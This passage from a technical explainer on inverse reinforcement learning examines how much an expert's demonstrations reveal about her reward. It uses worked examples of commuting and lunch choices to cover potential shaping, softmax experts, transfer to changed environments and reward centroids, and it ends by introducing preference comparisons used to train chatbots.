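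An optimal expert reveals little about the reward. With 10 states, 4 actions and 12 steps, a reward function has 480 entries. If the expert never randomises, the formula also has 480 free numbers, made up of 120 values of V and 360 penalties. Her demonstrations therefore rule out some reward functions, but only through inequalities. If she does randomise, each tie between actions adds an equation. Metelli and colleagues note that only the set of actions she takes matters, not how often she takes each one, since she can mix only actions that are equally good.

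Suppose Mira's colleague Jonas chooses among the same bakery, café and canteen, with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ between 0 and 1, and always goes to the bakery. If he is optimal, r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃. The difference between the bakery and the café, r₁ − r₂, can then be anything from 0 to 1. The difference between the café and the canteen, r₂ − r₃, can be anything from −1, as under (1, 0, 1), to 1, as under (1, 1, 0), so observing him doesn't narrow its range at all. Someone who books lunch for Jonas can safely choose the bakery, but can't tell from his choices which of the other two he would prefer when it is closed.

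### What the noise adds

Now suppose that Jonas goes to the bakery on 50% of days, to the café on 30% and to the canteen on 20%. The usual model for such an expert is the *softmax* rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

where b runs over all available actions, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a plus the value of what follows, and σ is the noise level. Rawat and Rust describe the two extremes: as σ falls to zero, the expert always takes the best action, and as σ grows without limit, she takes all actions equally often. With two options and a single choice, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

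If the observer knows that σ = 1, the ratio of any two shares gives the difference between the rewards:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.511

r₂ − r₃ = ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.405

r₁ − r₃ = ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.916

Every difference is point-identified. The reward itself is not, since all three numbers can still shift together, though only within a range of 0.084.

An observer who does not know the noise level σ must multiply each reward difference by it. The largest difference, 0.916σ, cannot exceed 1, so σ is at most 1.091 and r₁ − r₂ is at most 0.557. The difference r₁ − r₂ has no positive lower limit, because the shares would be the same if Jonas cared very little where he ate and chose with very little noise. The shares do show that the reward gap between the bakery and the café is 55.7% of the gap between the bakery and the canteen. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic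 Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) follow the standard practice of setting the noise level to 1 and expressing all rewards in that unit.

| Assumption about Jonas | r₁ − r₂ | r₂ − r₃ | Minimax error for r₁ − r₂ | Minimax regret if the bakery is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, always at the bakery | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy, noise level 1 | 0.511 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
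| Noisy, noise level unknown | above 0, up to 0.557 | above 0, up to 0.443 | 0.279 | 0 |

The observer can tell from the noisy expert's choices that the café is the better substitute, even if he doesn't know the noise level. If he watches the optimal expert instead, he can only guess between the café and the canteen.

### Where the noise comes from

Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the softmax rule separately. In *dynamic discrete choice*, the economists' version of the problem, Jonas's mood adds a random shock to the reward of each place each day, and he goes wherever the total is highest. The observer cannot see these shocks. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that he chooses each place.

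In the machine-learning version, the expert maximises her reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly she spreads her choices. For a single choice with σ = 1, she picks probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) · Q(a) − Σ q(a) · ln q(a)

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives ln q(a) = Q(a) + constant, which is softmax again. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models also coincide in problems with many steps if the shocks average zero. The same reward then gives the same policy in both models, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust doubt that the entropy version describes people, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own choices.

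A third interpretation is that the noise is error. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe the softmax rule as a model of someone who cannot optimise fully.

The inferred rewards are the same under all three readings, but the loss Jonas suffers when an option disappears can differ. Suppose the bakery closes for good. Under every reading, Jonas will now go to the café on 60% of days and to the canteen on 40%. His average reward falls from 0.5r₁ + 0.3r₂ + 0.2r₃ to 0.6r₂ + 0.4r₃, a loss of 0.337. If his visits to the café and the canteen were errors, this is his whole loss. If they reflected moods, he also loses the chance to eat at the bakery when he is in the mood for it, and his total loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. More data on where Jonas eats would not show which figure is right.

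### What each expert reveals in longer problems

In a problem with several steps, an expert's choice depends on what she expects to do later. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert chooses with noise now but rates each action as if she would act optimally from the next step on. An *entropy-maximising* expert takes her later noise into account and values it. If two equally good paths lie beyond the park gate, an entropy-maximising expert with σ = 1 rates reaching the gate ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than if there were only one path, while a Boltzmann-rational expert rates it the same in both cases.

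So although the same reward can lead these two experts to behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that they leave the same ambiguity. For a given noise level, unlimited data on either policy determine the reward up to two changes. One is potential shaping, which moves reward between a state and the states before it. The other, which they call *S′-redistribution*, matters only if rewards depend on the next state. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing their average. For example, Mira might gain 1 whenever she finds the gate open and lose 4 whenever she finds it shut. Since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, these rewards would not affect her choice of route, and nobody could detect them by watching her choose.

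Skalse and colleagues prove that if an optimal expert takes every best action at least sometimes, her policy determines the reward only up to *optimality-preserving transformations*. Such a transformation takes any new value function and assigns rewards under which the best actions achieve this value exactly and all other actions fall short of it. These are the rewards given by the explicit formula when every action the expert avoids has a penalty above zero. The result requires her to take every best action because an expert who always goes to the bakery might otherwise like the café just as much.

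Both results concern an expert whose policy is known in every state. An observer who sees only her trajectories learns nothing about the rewards in unreachable states. A noisy expert eventually visits every reachable state, because she takes every action with positive probability. An optimal expert may never visit some reachable states, and the observer can then rule out only rewards there that are high enough to make up for what she would lose by going.

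Noisy experts are therefore more informative than optimal ones, but Skalse and colleagues find that all three kinds of expert provide enough information to determine an optimal policy in the same environment.

### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

Many questions require knowing more than the best policy but less than the full reward. Mira's friend may want to know how much better the park policy is than the road policy, or how two imperfect policies compare. Observing an optimal expert gives only a range for such differences. In a paper first posted in December 2025, van der Laan and colleagues prove that observing an expert who follows the softmax rule determines them exactly, although the reward remains unidentified.

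The proof takes only a few lines. Set the noise level to 1, let the problem be discounted, and define the soft value of a state as

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, b))

This is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax rule, so taking the logarithm of the whole rule gives

ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. Substituting this gives

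ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The right-hand side is the reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential. So the logarithm of the expert's policy is one of the rewards that fit her behaviour. Anyone who knows how often she takes each action can compute it without knowing r or V.

Now use ln π as the reward and evaluate any policy, not necessarily the expert's. As always with potential shaping, the values of intermediate states cancel and only that of the starting state is left:

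J(policy, with ln π as the reward) = J(policy, with r as the reward) − E[V(s₀)]

The last term is the same for every policy, so it disappears from the difference between two policies:

J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) is the same with ln π as with r

The same holds for every other reward that fits the expert, since van der Laan and colleagues also show that all of them differ from r by potential shaping.

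Mira's morning ends at the office, so the calculation works with γ = 1. Her rewards are again 0.9 for the park ride and 0.5 for the road ride, so heading for the park is worth 0.82 and heading for the road 0.5. Under the softmax rule, she heads for the park on 1/(1 + e^−0.32) ≈ 57.9% of mornings. The friend, who does not know Mira's rewards but has counted the mornings, uses ln 0.579 ≈ −0.546 as the reward for heading for the park and ln 0.421 ≈ −0.866 for heading for the road. Everything after that gets a reward of ln 1 = 0, because Mira has no further choices.

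| | Mira's reward | Logarithm of her policy |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the park policy | 0.820 | −0.546 |
| Return of the road policy | 0.500 | −0.866 |
| Difference | 0.320 | 0.320 |

Both returns are too low by 1.366, the soft value of being at home, but the difference between them is exactly right. The friend still cannot tell whether Mira enjoys her mornings, because rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two rides would lead to the same 57.9%, and so would the pseudo-reward, under which both rides are worth nothing.

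Van der Laan and colleagues extend the result to an expert who loses some of her options and chooses again by the softmax rule. Their extension covers the closed bakery, where the average loss of 0.337 follows directly from the logarithms of Jonas's three shares.

The cancellation requires the discount factor and the transition probabilities to stay the same. For example, if the park gate were always open, the true difference between Mira's policies would be 0.4, but the pseudo-reward would still give 0.32.

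The comparison with an optimal expert is now quite direct. One can rearrange the equation for ln π to read

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + ln π(a | s)

This is the formula for the optimal expert's feasible set, with the known number ln π(a | s) replacing the unknown penalty. The observer still has one free number for each state, but no longer has one for each action the expert avoids. The method fails if an action has probability zero, because ln π(a | s) is then minus infinity.

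It is also sensitive to actions that are merely rare. Taking an action once in 1,000 decisions instead of once in 100 lowers that action's pseudo-reward by 2.3, seven times the difference between Mira's two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues assume that no action's probability falls below some positive minimum. Under that and further conditions, they give estimates with confidence intervals whose width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories. More data help here because the quantity is identified.

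### Fixing the free number by convention

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved in 2002 that, in dynamic discrete choice models, two rewards lead to the same choices only if they differ by a potential. They also showed that setting the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, to zero removes this ambiguity. Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is the classic application of such models, and Kang uses it to illustrate an anchor action.

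Kang goes through the calculation in three steps. First, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference between their Q-values. Second, the anchor action has no immediate reward, so its Q-value is just the discounted value of what follows. This gives an equation with only the soft value unknown:

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | anchor action] − ln π(anchor action | s)

It has exactly one bounded solution. Third, V and the choice probabilities determine every Q-value, and subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives the reward.

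For Mira, let the anchor at home be heading for the road. In the park and on the road, riding on is the only action, so it has to be the anchor, and V(park) and V(road) are both zero. At home, V = −ln 0.421 ≈ 0.866. The reward for heading for the park is then −0.546 + 0.866 = 0.32, and every other reward is zero. This answer is unique but wrong about what Mira likes, since she enjoys the rides and not the moment of setting off. It still gives the correct difference between her policies.

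Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which choice behaviour the model can represent. That is right as long as the reward is used only to compare policies in the same environment. Interpreting the numbers as Mira's actual likes requires the anchor action's true reward to be zero. Van der Laan and colleagues say this may be reasonable for an outside option, such as buying nothing. They generalise the method by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If another source provides that average, such as data with recorded rewards, there is evidence for the assumption.

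### Estimating the feasible set from a sample

So far the observer has known the expert's policy and the environment exactly. In practice the observer has to estimate both, and errors about the environment can be as misleading as errors about the expert. Lindner and colleagues describe an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. She may still prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. The observer can't learn anything about her reward without finding out how hard the treasure is to reach.

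Ng and Russell described the feasible set by inequalities. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli gave an explicit formula for it in *Provably efficient learning of transferable rewards* and were the first to ask how many samples are needed to estimate the set. Metelli and colleagues asked a stricter version of this question in 2023. They call an estimated set accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in each entry, and vice versa. The smallest ε for which this holds is the *Hausdorff distance* between the sets.

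If the estimated set is accurate to within ε by this measure, each end of the error interval for a difference such as r₁ − r₂ is off by at most 2ε. More data reduce this sampling error, but the distance between the ends remains.

In the setting of Metelli and colleagues, the observer has a simulator and can try any action in any state at any step. They prove that, in the hardest problems, every method needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as

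(H³ · S · A / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and δ the accepted probability of failure. They also prove that sampling every state, action and step equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many samples.

The lower and upper bounds grow at the same rate, but their values are far apart. For 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a confidence of 99%, the formulas place the required number of samples between a lower bound of about 29,000 and an upper bound of about 7.3 billion.

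Without a simulator, the observer has to travel to a state before he can learn about it. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, explores where uncertainty about the reward matters most. In the worst case, it needs a number of samples proportional to H⁵SA/ε², which matches their bound for uniform sampling with a simulator. Their bound is not directly comparable with that of Metelli and colleagues because they use a different measure of accuracy, based on the resulting policies. In their 2022 simulations of an environment with four paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reach a fixed level of regret, compared with 17,800 for random exploration and 1,900 for uniform sampling with a simulator.

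If the data are a fixed log, the observer cannot collect more. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that work from 2024 replaced the feasible set in this case with two sets, an inner one that contains only feasible rewards and an outer one that contains all of them. They are the tightest such sets that one can learn from the log.

Extra assumptions about the reward make the true feasible set smaller, but they may also make it harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues show this for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to a certain state with a probability of 50.1%, and the alternative leads there with a probability of 50%. The expert's choice then implies that she likes this state at least as much as the other possible one. But if the observer estimates the probability for her action at 49.9%, he will conclude the opposite. The true and estimated feasible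 sets are then far apart, however small the error in the probability. If the reward could also depend on the action, a tiny reward for the action itself could make up for the error. Under another common assumption, that the best action beats the others by some minimum margin, a small estimation error can leave no feasible reward, even though everything the observer assumed is true.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

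Real demonstrations often come from several people of differing skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) treats this case without a model of noise. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how much return she loses compared with the best policy. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator loses more than her limit under it.

A suboptimal demonstrator can give the observer information that an optimal one cannot. Suppose that Jonas always chooses the bakery, but the colleague who sometimes fetches his lunch always goes to the café. He assures her that this lowers his reward by at most 0.1. His choices show that r₁ − r₂ is at least 0, and hers, together with his assurance, show that it is at most 0.1, so the minimax error falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

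Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator always shrinks the feasible set if her limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time she spends outside those pairs. With 20 visited pairs and 40% of her time spent elsewhere, the guarantee holds if her limit is below 0.02. This threshold is less strict than it looks because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1 over all states and actions.

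They also measure how close the feasible set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, using the largest loss of the truly optimal policy under any feasible reward. One guarantee applies if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy. Another does not require near-optimal behavior. Suppose that, under some candidate reward, the truly optimal policy loses more than δ, and a demonstrator whose loss is limited to ε does worse than that policy by more than ε − δ. The demonstrator's total loss then exceeds ε, so the candidate is not feasible. If the demonstrators are varied enough to exclude every candidate under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ, the measure is at most δ.

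The constant reward limits what this can achieve. Every policy earns the same return under it, so no demonstrator loses anything. If all the declared limits are above zero, rewards close to the constant one are therefore feasible too, including some under which the truly optimal policy is the worst, with a small loss. That loss can be as large as the smallest declared limit, unless no reward allows a loss that large. A tight guarantee therefore requires at least one demonstrator with a small limit, though the demonstrators may behave quite differently from the optimal policy.

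Kim and colleagues compare their method with two that return a single reward, one based on the softmax model and one on ranking the demonstrators. For each, they construct cases in which their own bound is arbitrarily small while the other method's error stays above a fixed amount. A fitted softmax model tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if they do it out of habit or lack of skill.

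Demonstrators may also improve while the observer is watching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an expert who is still learning her own reward, such as Jonas in his first weeks at a new job. If the observer knows only that Jonas's average regret per day tends to zero, the observer can do well by guessing each day that Jonas's favourite is the place he visited the day before. The total regret of these guesses is at most 1 more than Jonas's own. But no method can guarantee that its estimates of the rewards themselves will become accurate, since many different sets of rewards have the same favourite. If Jonas instead follows the softmax rule with a known noise level, and his estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, the observer can recover the rewards from the share of visits Jonas makes to each place, provided that the observer knows the sum of the rewards.

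## Using an expert's reward in a changed environment

People often infer a reward in one environment to use it in another. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and in 2022 published predictions for other tax rates. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Engineers face a similar task when they learn a reward in a simulator and use it to train a robot for the real world.

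Watching an expert who follows the softmax rule is enough to determine the difference in return between any two policies, as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, the same observations may not be enough to determine even which of two actions is better.

### The tram and the ferry

Suppose Mira takes either the tram to the pool or the ferry to the library on Fridays. She has a reward for each ride and one for each destination, all between 0 and 1. In the long run, she takes the tram on 73.1% of Fridays. If her noise level is 1, her rewards for the tram and the pool add up to ln(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1 more than her rewards for the ferry and the library.

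Let u be the tram ride's lead over the ferry ride, and v the pool's lead over the library. Mira's friend knows that u + v = 1, but not how much of that total comes from the ride. Because the leads sum to 1 and neither can exceed 1, neither can be negative.

Now the operator swaps the destinations, so that the tram goes to the library and the ferry to the pool. The tram's total lead becomes

u − v = 2u − 1

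The tram's lead can be anything from −1, if Mira cares only about the pool (u = 0), to 1, if she cares only about the ride (u = 1). Always taking the tram or always taking the ferry can therefore give her 1 less reward than the better choice, while tossing a coin gives her at most 0.5 less. If Mira were an optimal expert who always took the tram, the friend would know only that u + v is at least 0. The tram's lead after the swap could then be anything from −2 to 2, and a coin toss could give her 1 less reward than the better choice.

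The problem comes from potential shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues write the difference between any two rewards that fit a softmax expert as

c(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · c(s′)

where c can be any function of the state. In the old environment, this adds the same amount, c(s₀), to the return of every policy. But the formula contains the old transition probabilities p and the old discount factor γ. If these change to p′ and γ′, the return of a policy changes by

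c(s₀) + E[Σₜ γ′ᵗ Σ (γ′p′(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) − γp(s′ | sₜ, aₜ)) · c(s′)]

where the inner sum runs over next states s′ and the expectation is over what happens in the new environment. The second term is zero if nothing has changed. Otherwise it generally depends on the policy, so it no longer cancels when one compares two policies. For example, moving 0.1 of Mira's reward from the tram ride to the pool makes no difference before the swap. Afterwards it takes 0.1 from the tram and adds 0.1 to the ferry, which changes the tram's lead by 0.2.

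A convention that was harmless before the change can give a wrong prediction after it. The anchor method sets the reward of one action in each state to zero. Mira has only one action at the pool and one at the library, so the method sets both rewards to zero and assigns the whole lead of 1 to the tram ride. The friend would then predict that Mira will still take the tram on 73.1% of Fridays. But if Mira's actual rewards are 0.5 for the tram, 0.2 for the ferry, 0.9 for the pool and 0.2 for the library, then u is 0.3 and v is 0.7. The tram's lead after the swap is therefore −0.4, and she will take it on only 40.1% of Fridays.

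### Rewards that depend on the next state

Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that the problem is worse if a reward can depend on where an action leads. For any two environments with the same states and actions, one can choose any average reward for each action whose transition probabilities differ between them. Some reward function will then produce exactly those averages in the second environment, while giving every action the same average reward as the target reward does in the first.

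The proof needs only two linear equations for each changed action. Mira's park gate is open on 80% of mornings, and suppose that this rises to 90%. Let x be an extra reward for finding the gate open and y one for finding it shut. To go unnoticed in the old environment and add a chosen amount L in the new one, they have to satisfy

0.8x + 0.2y = 0

0.9x + 0.1y = L

These equations always have a solution, x = 2L and y = −8L. A solution also exists for any number of next states, because two different lists of probabilities that each sum to 1 cannot be multiples of each other.

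For L = −0.5, Mira loses 1 when the gate is open and gains 4 when it is shut. Without these extras, heading for the park would be worth 0.86 in the new environment and heading for the road 0.5. With them, the park is worth 0.36, so the road is better. Her friend could not have predicted this from her old behaviour. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no data source that can be computed from Q-values can guarantee a successful transfer. Such sources include demonstrations by optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising experts.

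The theorem allows rewards of any size. If the reward for each outcome lies between 0 and 1, two rewards with the same average at 80% have averages that differ by at most 0.125 at 90%. So when rewards are bounded, a small change in the environment causes only a limited error.

The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on whether the gate is open or shut. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, they cannot be redistributed between outcomes, and the theorem no longer applies. Potential shaping is still possible, though, which is why the friend could not tell whether the tram or the ferry was better after the swap, even though their rewards depend only on the state and the action.

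Demonstrations leave one free number for each state in a state–action reward, even when next states are random. The potential shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, but replacing Φ(s′) with its average over the next states gives a change that depends only on the state and the action, and the expert's behaviour stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues use this form. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues say that state–action rewards usually rule out some potential shaping as well, since the shaping term depends on the next state, but this is too optimistic for demonstrations.

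### What a second environment or a second expert adds

Suppose both lines went to the pool for a while before the swap, and Mira took the tram on 57.4% of Fridays during that time. Both options include the pool, so its reward cancels, and the friend learns that u = ln(0.574/0.426) ≈ 0.3. Then v = 0.7 and the tram's lead after the swap is −0.4, so the friend can now recommend the ferry without risk of error.

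Neither set of Fridays would have been enough alone. Moving reward from the tram ride to the pool changes Mira's choices only when both lines go to the pool, while raising the pool's reward changes them only in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two data sources each rule out reward functions that the other allows, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either one alone. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, which makes a second environment more promising than a second kind of data.

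A second person can serve the same purpose. Suppose Mira's brother has the same rewards but counts anything after the ride only half as much. For him the tram and the pool lead by u + 0.5v = 0.65, so he takes the tram on 65.7% of Fridays in the original environment. Subtracting 0.65 from Mira's lead of 1 gives 0.5v = 0.35, so v is again 0.7. But the friend has to know both discount factors and be right that Mira and her brother have the same rewards.

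Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave a general condition for softmax experts in 2021, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two experts share a reward but differ in their environment, their discount factor or both. A change to the reward goes unnoticed in both cases only if one can write it as potential shaping in each:

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) · w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) · w₂(s′)

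for every state and action. If constant functions are the only solutions, the two experts together determine the reward up to one number added everywhere. Different discount factors are therefore not always enough. If both lines went to the pool, Mira and her brother would each reveal only u, however impatient he was.

In 2022, Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With S states and A actions, the condition is a set of S × A linear equations in 2S unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1. It cannot have rank 2S, because constants are always a solution. With 10 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 40 rows and 20 columns and must have rank 19. Rolland and colleagues also consider experts whose behaviour does not determine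 the reward. That behaviour can still be enough to find the best policy in a new environment if every change to the reward that it leaves open is also potential shaping there.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a small sample is enough. Suppose that, instead of both lines going to the pool, the tram had gone to the library by mistake on one Friday in ten, and Mira knew this. The tram's lead would have been 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.93, counting the library as zero. The difference from the original lead is 0.1v = 0.07, which identifies v. But an error of 0.01 in either lead causes an error of 0.1 in v.

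These results rely on noise, but in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh studied optimal experts and let the observer choose the environments. If the observer can set any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of experiments determines the reward as closely as desired, up to its scale and an added constant. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

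Lotteries show how this is possible. Suppose the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The expert chooses between a third state and a lottery that leads to the best or the worst state with equal probability. If she prefers the third state, it is worth at least 0.5, and the next lottery can lead to the best state with probability 0.75. Each choice halves the interval, so ten choices locate the value to within 0.001. Few observers can redesign the world in this way, so Amin and Singh also study a fixed list of available environments. They show that choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best possible plan.

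### Choosing a policy when the set stays large

Without a second environment, one has to choose a policy while several rewards still fit the expert's behavior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, September 2025) sorts the existing methods for doing this into three groups.

"Best-case" methods take any feasible reward and use its optimal policy, which works if that reward is the right one. Lazzati and Metelli call these methods overly optimistic and cite experiments from 2016 to 2021 in which they often failed in new environments. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the feasible rewards. "On-average" methods weight each feasible reward and minimise the weighted average regret.

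After the swap, Mira should toss a coin under the worst-case rule. If all feasible rewards are weighted equally, u averages 0.5 and the tram's average lead is zero, so her options tie under the average rule. Both pure choices and the coin toss have an average regret of 0.188, but the coin toss halves the largest possible regret.

The two rules disagree if the friend knows slightly more. Suppose that Mira has told her that the tram ride is worth at least 0.3 more than the ferry ride. The tram's lead after the swap then lies between −0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.169. The worst-case rule chooses the probability q of taking the ferry so that both extremes are equally bad:

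q × 1 = (1 − q) × 0.4, which gives q = 2/7

| Rule | Choice | Largest possible regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feasible reward | Tram | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| Any feasible reward | Ferry | 1 | 0.239 |
| Worst case | Ferry two times in seven | 0.286 | 0.119 |
| Average | Tram | 0.4 | 0.070 |

The worst-case rule reduces the largest possible regret by 0.114 and raises the average regret by 0.049. Whether the rule is too cautious depends on how much one trusts the equal weights.

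The average rule is much easier to compute. The average regret of a policy is the average return of the best policies minus the policy's own average return. The first term does not depend on the policy chosen. Since return is linear in the reward, the second term equals the policy's return under the average reward. One can therefore minimize average regret by averaging the feasible rewards and solving a single ordinary planning problem.

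The worst-case regret of a fixed policy is hard to compute in general. The policy's regret is the largest of many linear functions of the reward, one for each policy that might be better. Regret is therefore a convex function of the reward, and a search for its maximum can get stuck at a local peak. With linear constraints, the maximum lies at a corner of the feasible set, but there may be too many corners to check. A cube with one dimension for each of 480 reward entries has 2⁴⁸⁰ corners, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴.

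### Reward centroids

The average rule needs weights on the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proposed equal weights for all rewards in the cube where every entry lies between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that equal weights on rewards can mean unequal weights on policies.

Their two-state example is like Jonas choosing between two cafés. He can stay for good at a café with one dish, or move to one with two dishes and never come back. A deterministic policy says whether he stays and which dish he would order at the second café, so there are four policies. If he is very patient, only the dish he ends up eating every day matters. The three dishes are equally likely to be the best, so staying is optimal with probability 1/3. Each of the two policies that stay therefore gets 1/6 of the cube's volume and each of the two that move gets 1/3, whereas equal treatment would give each policy 1/4.

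This may or may not be a fault. If nothing is known about the dishes, a café with two is more likely to serve the best one. Lazzati and Metelli want equal weights on policies because they assume no knowledge of which policy the expert will demonstrate. They also show that the cube gives all deterministic policies equal weight when averaged over every possible set of transition probabilities, so the imbalance comes from the particular environment.

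Their alternative starts from the formula for an optimal expert's feasible set, which builds each reward from a value function V and subtracts a penalty A for actions the expert avoids. They limit V and A instead of the reward. Each V(s) is uniformly distributed over an interval around zero, and each penalty A(s, a) is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum. They adjust the width of the interval for V so that every deterministic policy gets the same volume.

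The average of the feasible rewards, their *centroid*, is then easy to find. V is zero on average, so the terms with V disappear. The penalty is zero for the expert's own action and half the maximum for any other. After shifting and rescaling, this gives

r(s, a) = 1 if the expert takes action a in state s, and 0 if she takes another action

In a state the expert never visits, any of the A actions could have been her choice, so each has an average probability of 1/A.

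For experts who choose with noise, a known logarithm replaces the penalty. If the expert visits every state, the centroids are

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) for an entropy-maximising expert

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − ln maxᵦ π(b | s) for a Boltzmann-rational expert

where b runs over the available actions. The first is the pseudo-reward of van der Laan and colleagues. In an unchanged environment, planning with any of the three centroids yields a policy that is optimal for the expert, provided that the model of her behaviour is right.

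None of these formulas contains the transition probabilities, so a fixed log of demonstrations is enough to estimate the centroids. If an optimal expert visits 12 states, and each appears in at least 10% of her trajectories, ln(12/0.01)/0.1 ≈ 71 trajectories recover the centroid exactly with a probability of 99%. But without the transition probabilities, the formulas can't account for a change in where an action leads. For Mira, the centroid is −0.313 for the tram, −1.313 for the ferry and 0 at both destinations. Like the anchor method, it assigns the whole lead of 1 to the tram ride, so the tram is still the best choice under this reward after the swap.

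Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version of this. If the expert visits every state and is either optimal and deterministic or Boltzmann-rational, then planning with her centroid in any new environment gives her best policy from the old one, unless constraints are added. The method then just copies the action she takes most often in each state.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment, each movement action took the agent in the opposite direction, and some runs also put certain cells off limits. They gave the method the expert's exact policy, so there was no sampling error. One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped, while another chose actions at random. They compared the results with a policy that matches the expert's visit distribution from the original environment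 as closely as possible in the new one.

The two policies were quite similar, as both repeated the expert's actions as far as possible in the cells she had visited. The centroid weighted these cells equally, while the matching policy gave more weight to those she had visited often. An agent may need to move differently from the expert to repeat her actions as often as possible. For the expert who stopped, a patient agent does best under the centroid by going to the cell where she stopped, because only there can it repeat her action at every step. The simulations illustrate the method but do not measure how much return the expert would lose.

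Fu, Luo and Levine showed in 2017 that the reward ln π could lead to errors in new environments. They turned to rewards that depend only on the state. For Mira, this means the rides do not matter, so u is 0, v is 1 and she should take the ferry.

| Approach | Advice after the swap | Mira's actual regret | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Toss a coin | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average over the cube | None, as all choices tie | 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 1 |
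| Centroid | Tram | 0.4 | 1 |
| Only destinations matter | Ferry | 0 | 1 |

The ferry is best only because Mira cares more about the pool than about the tram. If u were 0.7 instead of 0.3, she would make the same choices before the swap, but the tram would be best after it.

Lazzati and Metelli use their weights as a mathematical tool for finding a compromise between optimism and caution, and do not claim that the expert's reward follows them. The weights depend on the environment in which the expert acted, so two observers who watch her in different environments would start from different weights. Lazzati and Metelli also give an example in which weights that treat all policies equally in the old environment favour some policies in the new one, where the agent has to act.

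The worst-case rule requires limits on the rewards but no weights. Lazzati and Metelli point out that nobody knows what bias the choice of a cube for these limits introduces. If the limits are right, the rule's guarantee holds for every feasible reward. For two lines and two destinations, the calculation is trivial, and the coin toss is the only choice that limits Mira's regret to 0.5. In a large problem, finding the worst case may take too much computation, and the average rule is then easier to use if there is some evidence for the weights.

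## Comparisons between trajectories and between chatbot answers

Someone who watches Mira ride to work learns only about choices she faces. Comparisons don't have this limit, because her friend can describe any two trajectories, including ones Mira would never take, and ask which she prefers. Companies that train robots and chatbots collect such comparisons from labellers, who choose between two short clips or two answers. We assume for now that the labeller sees everything that happens in both and follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1.

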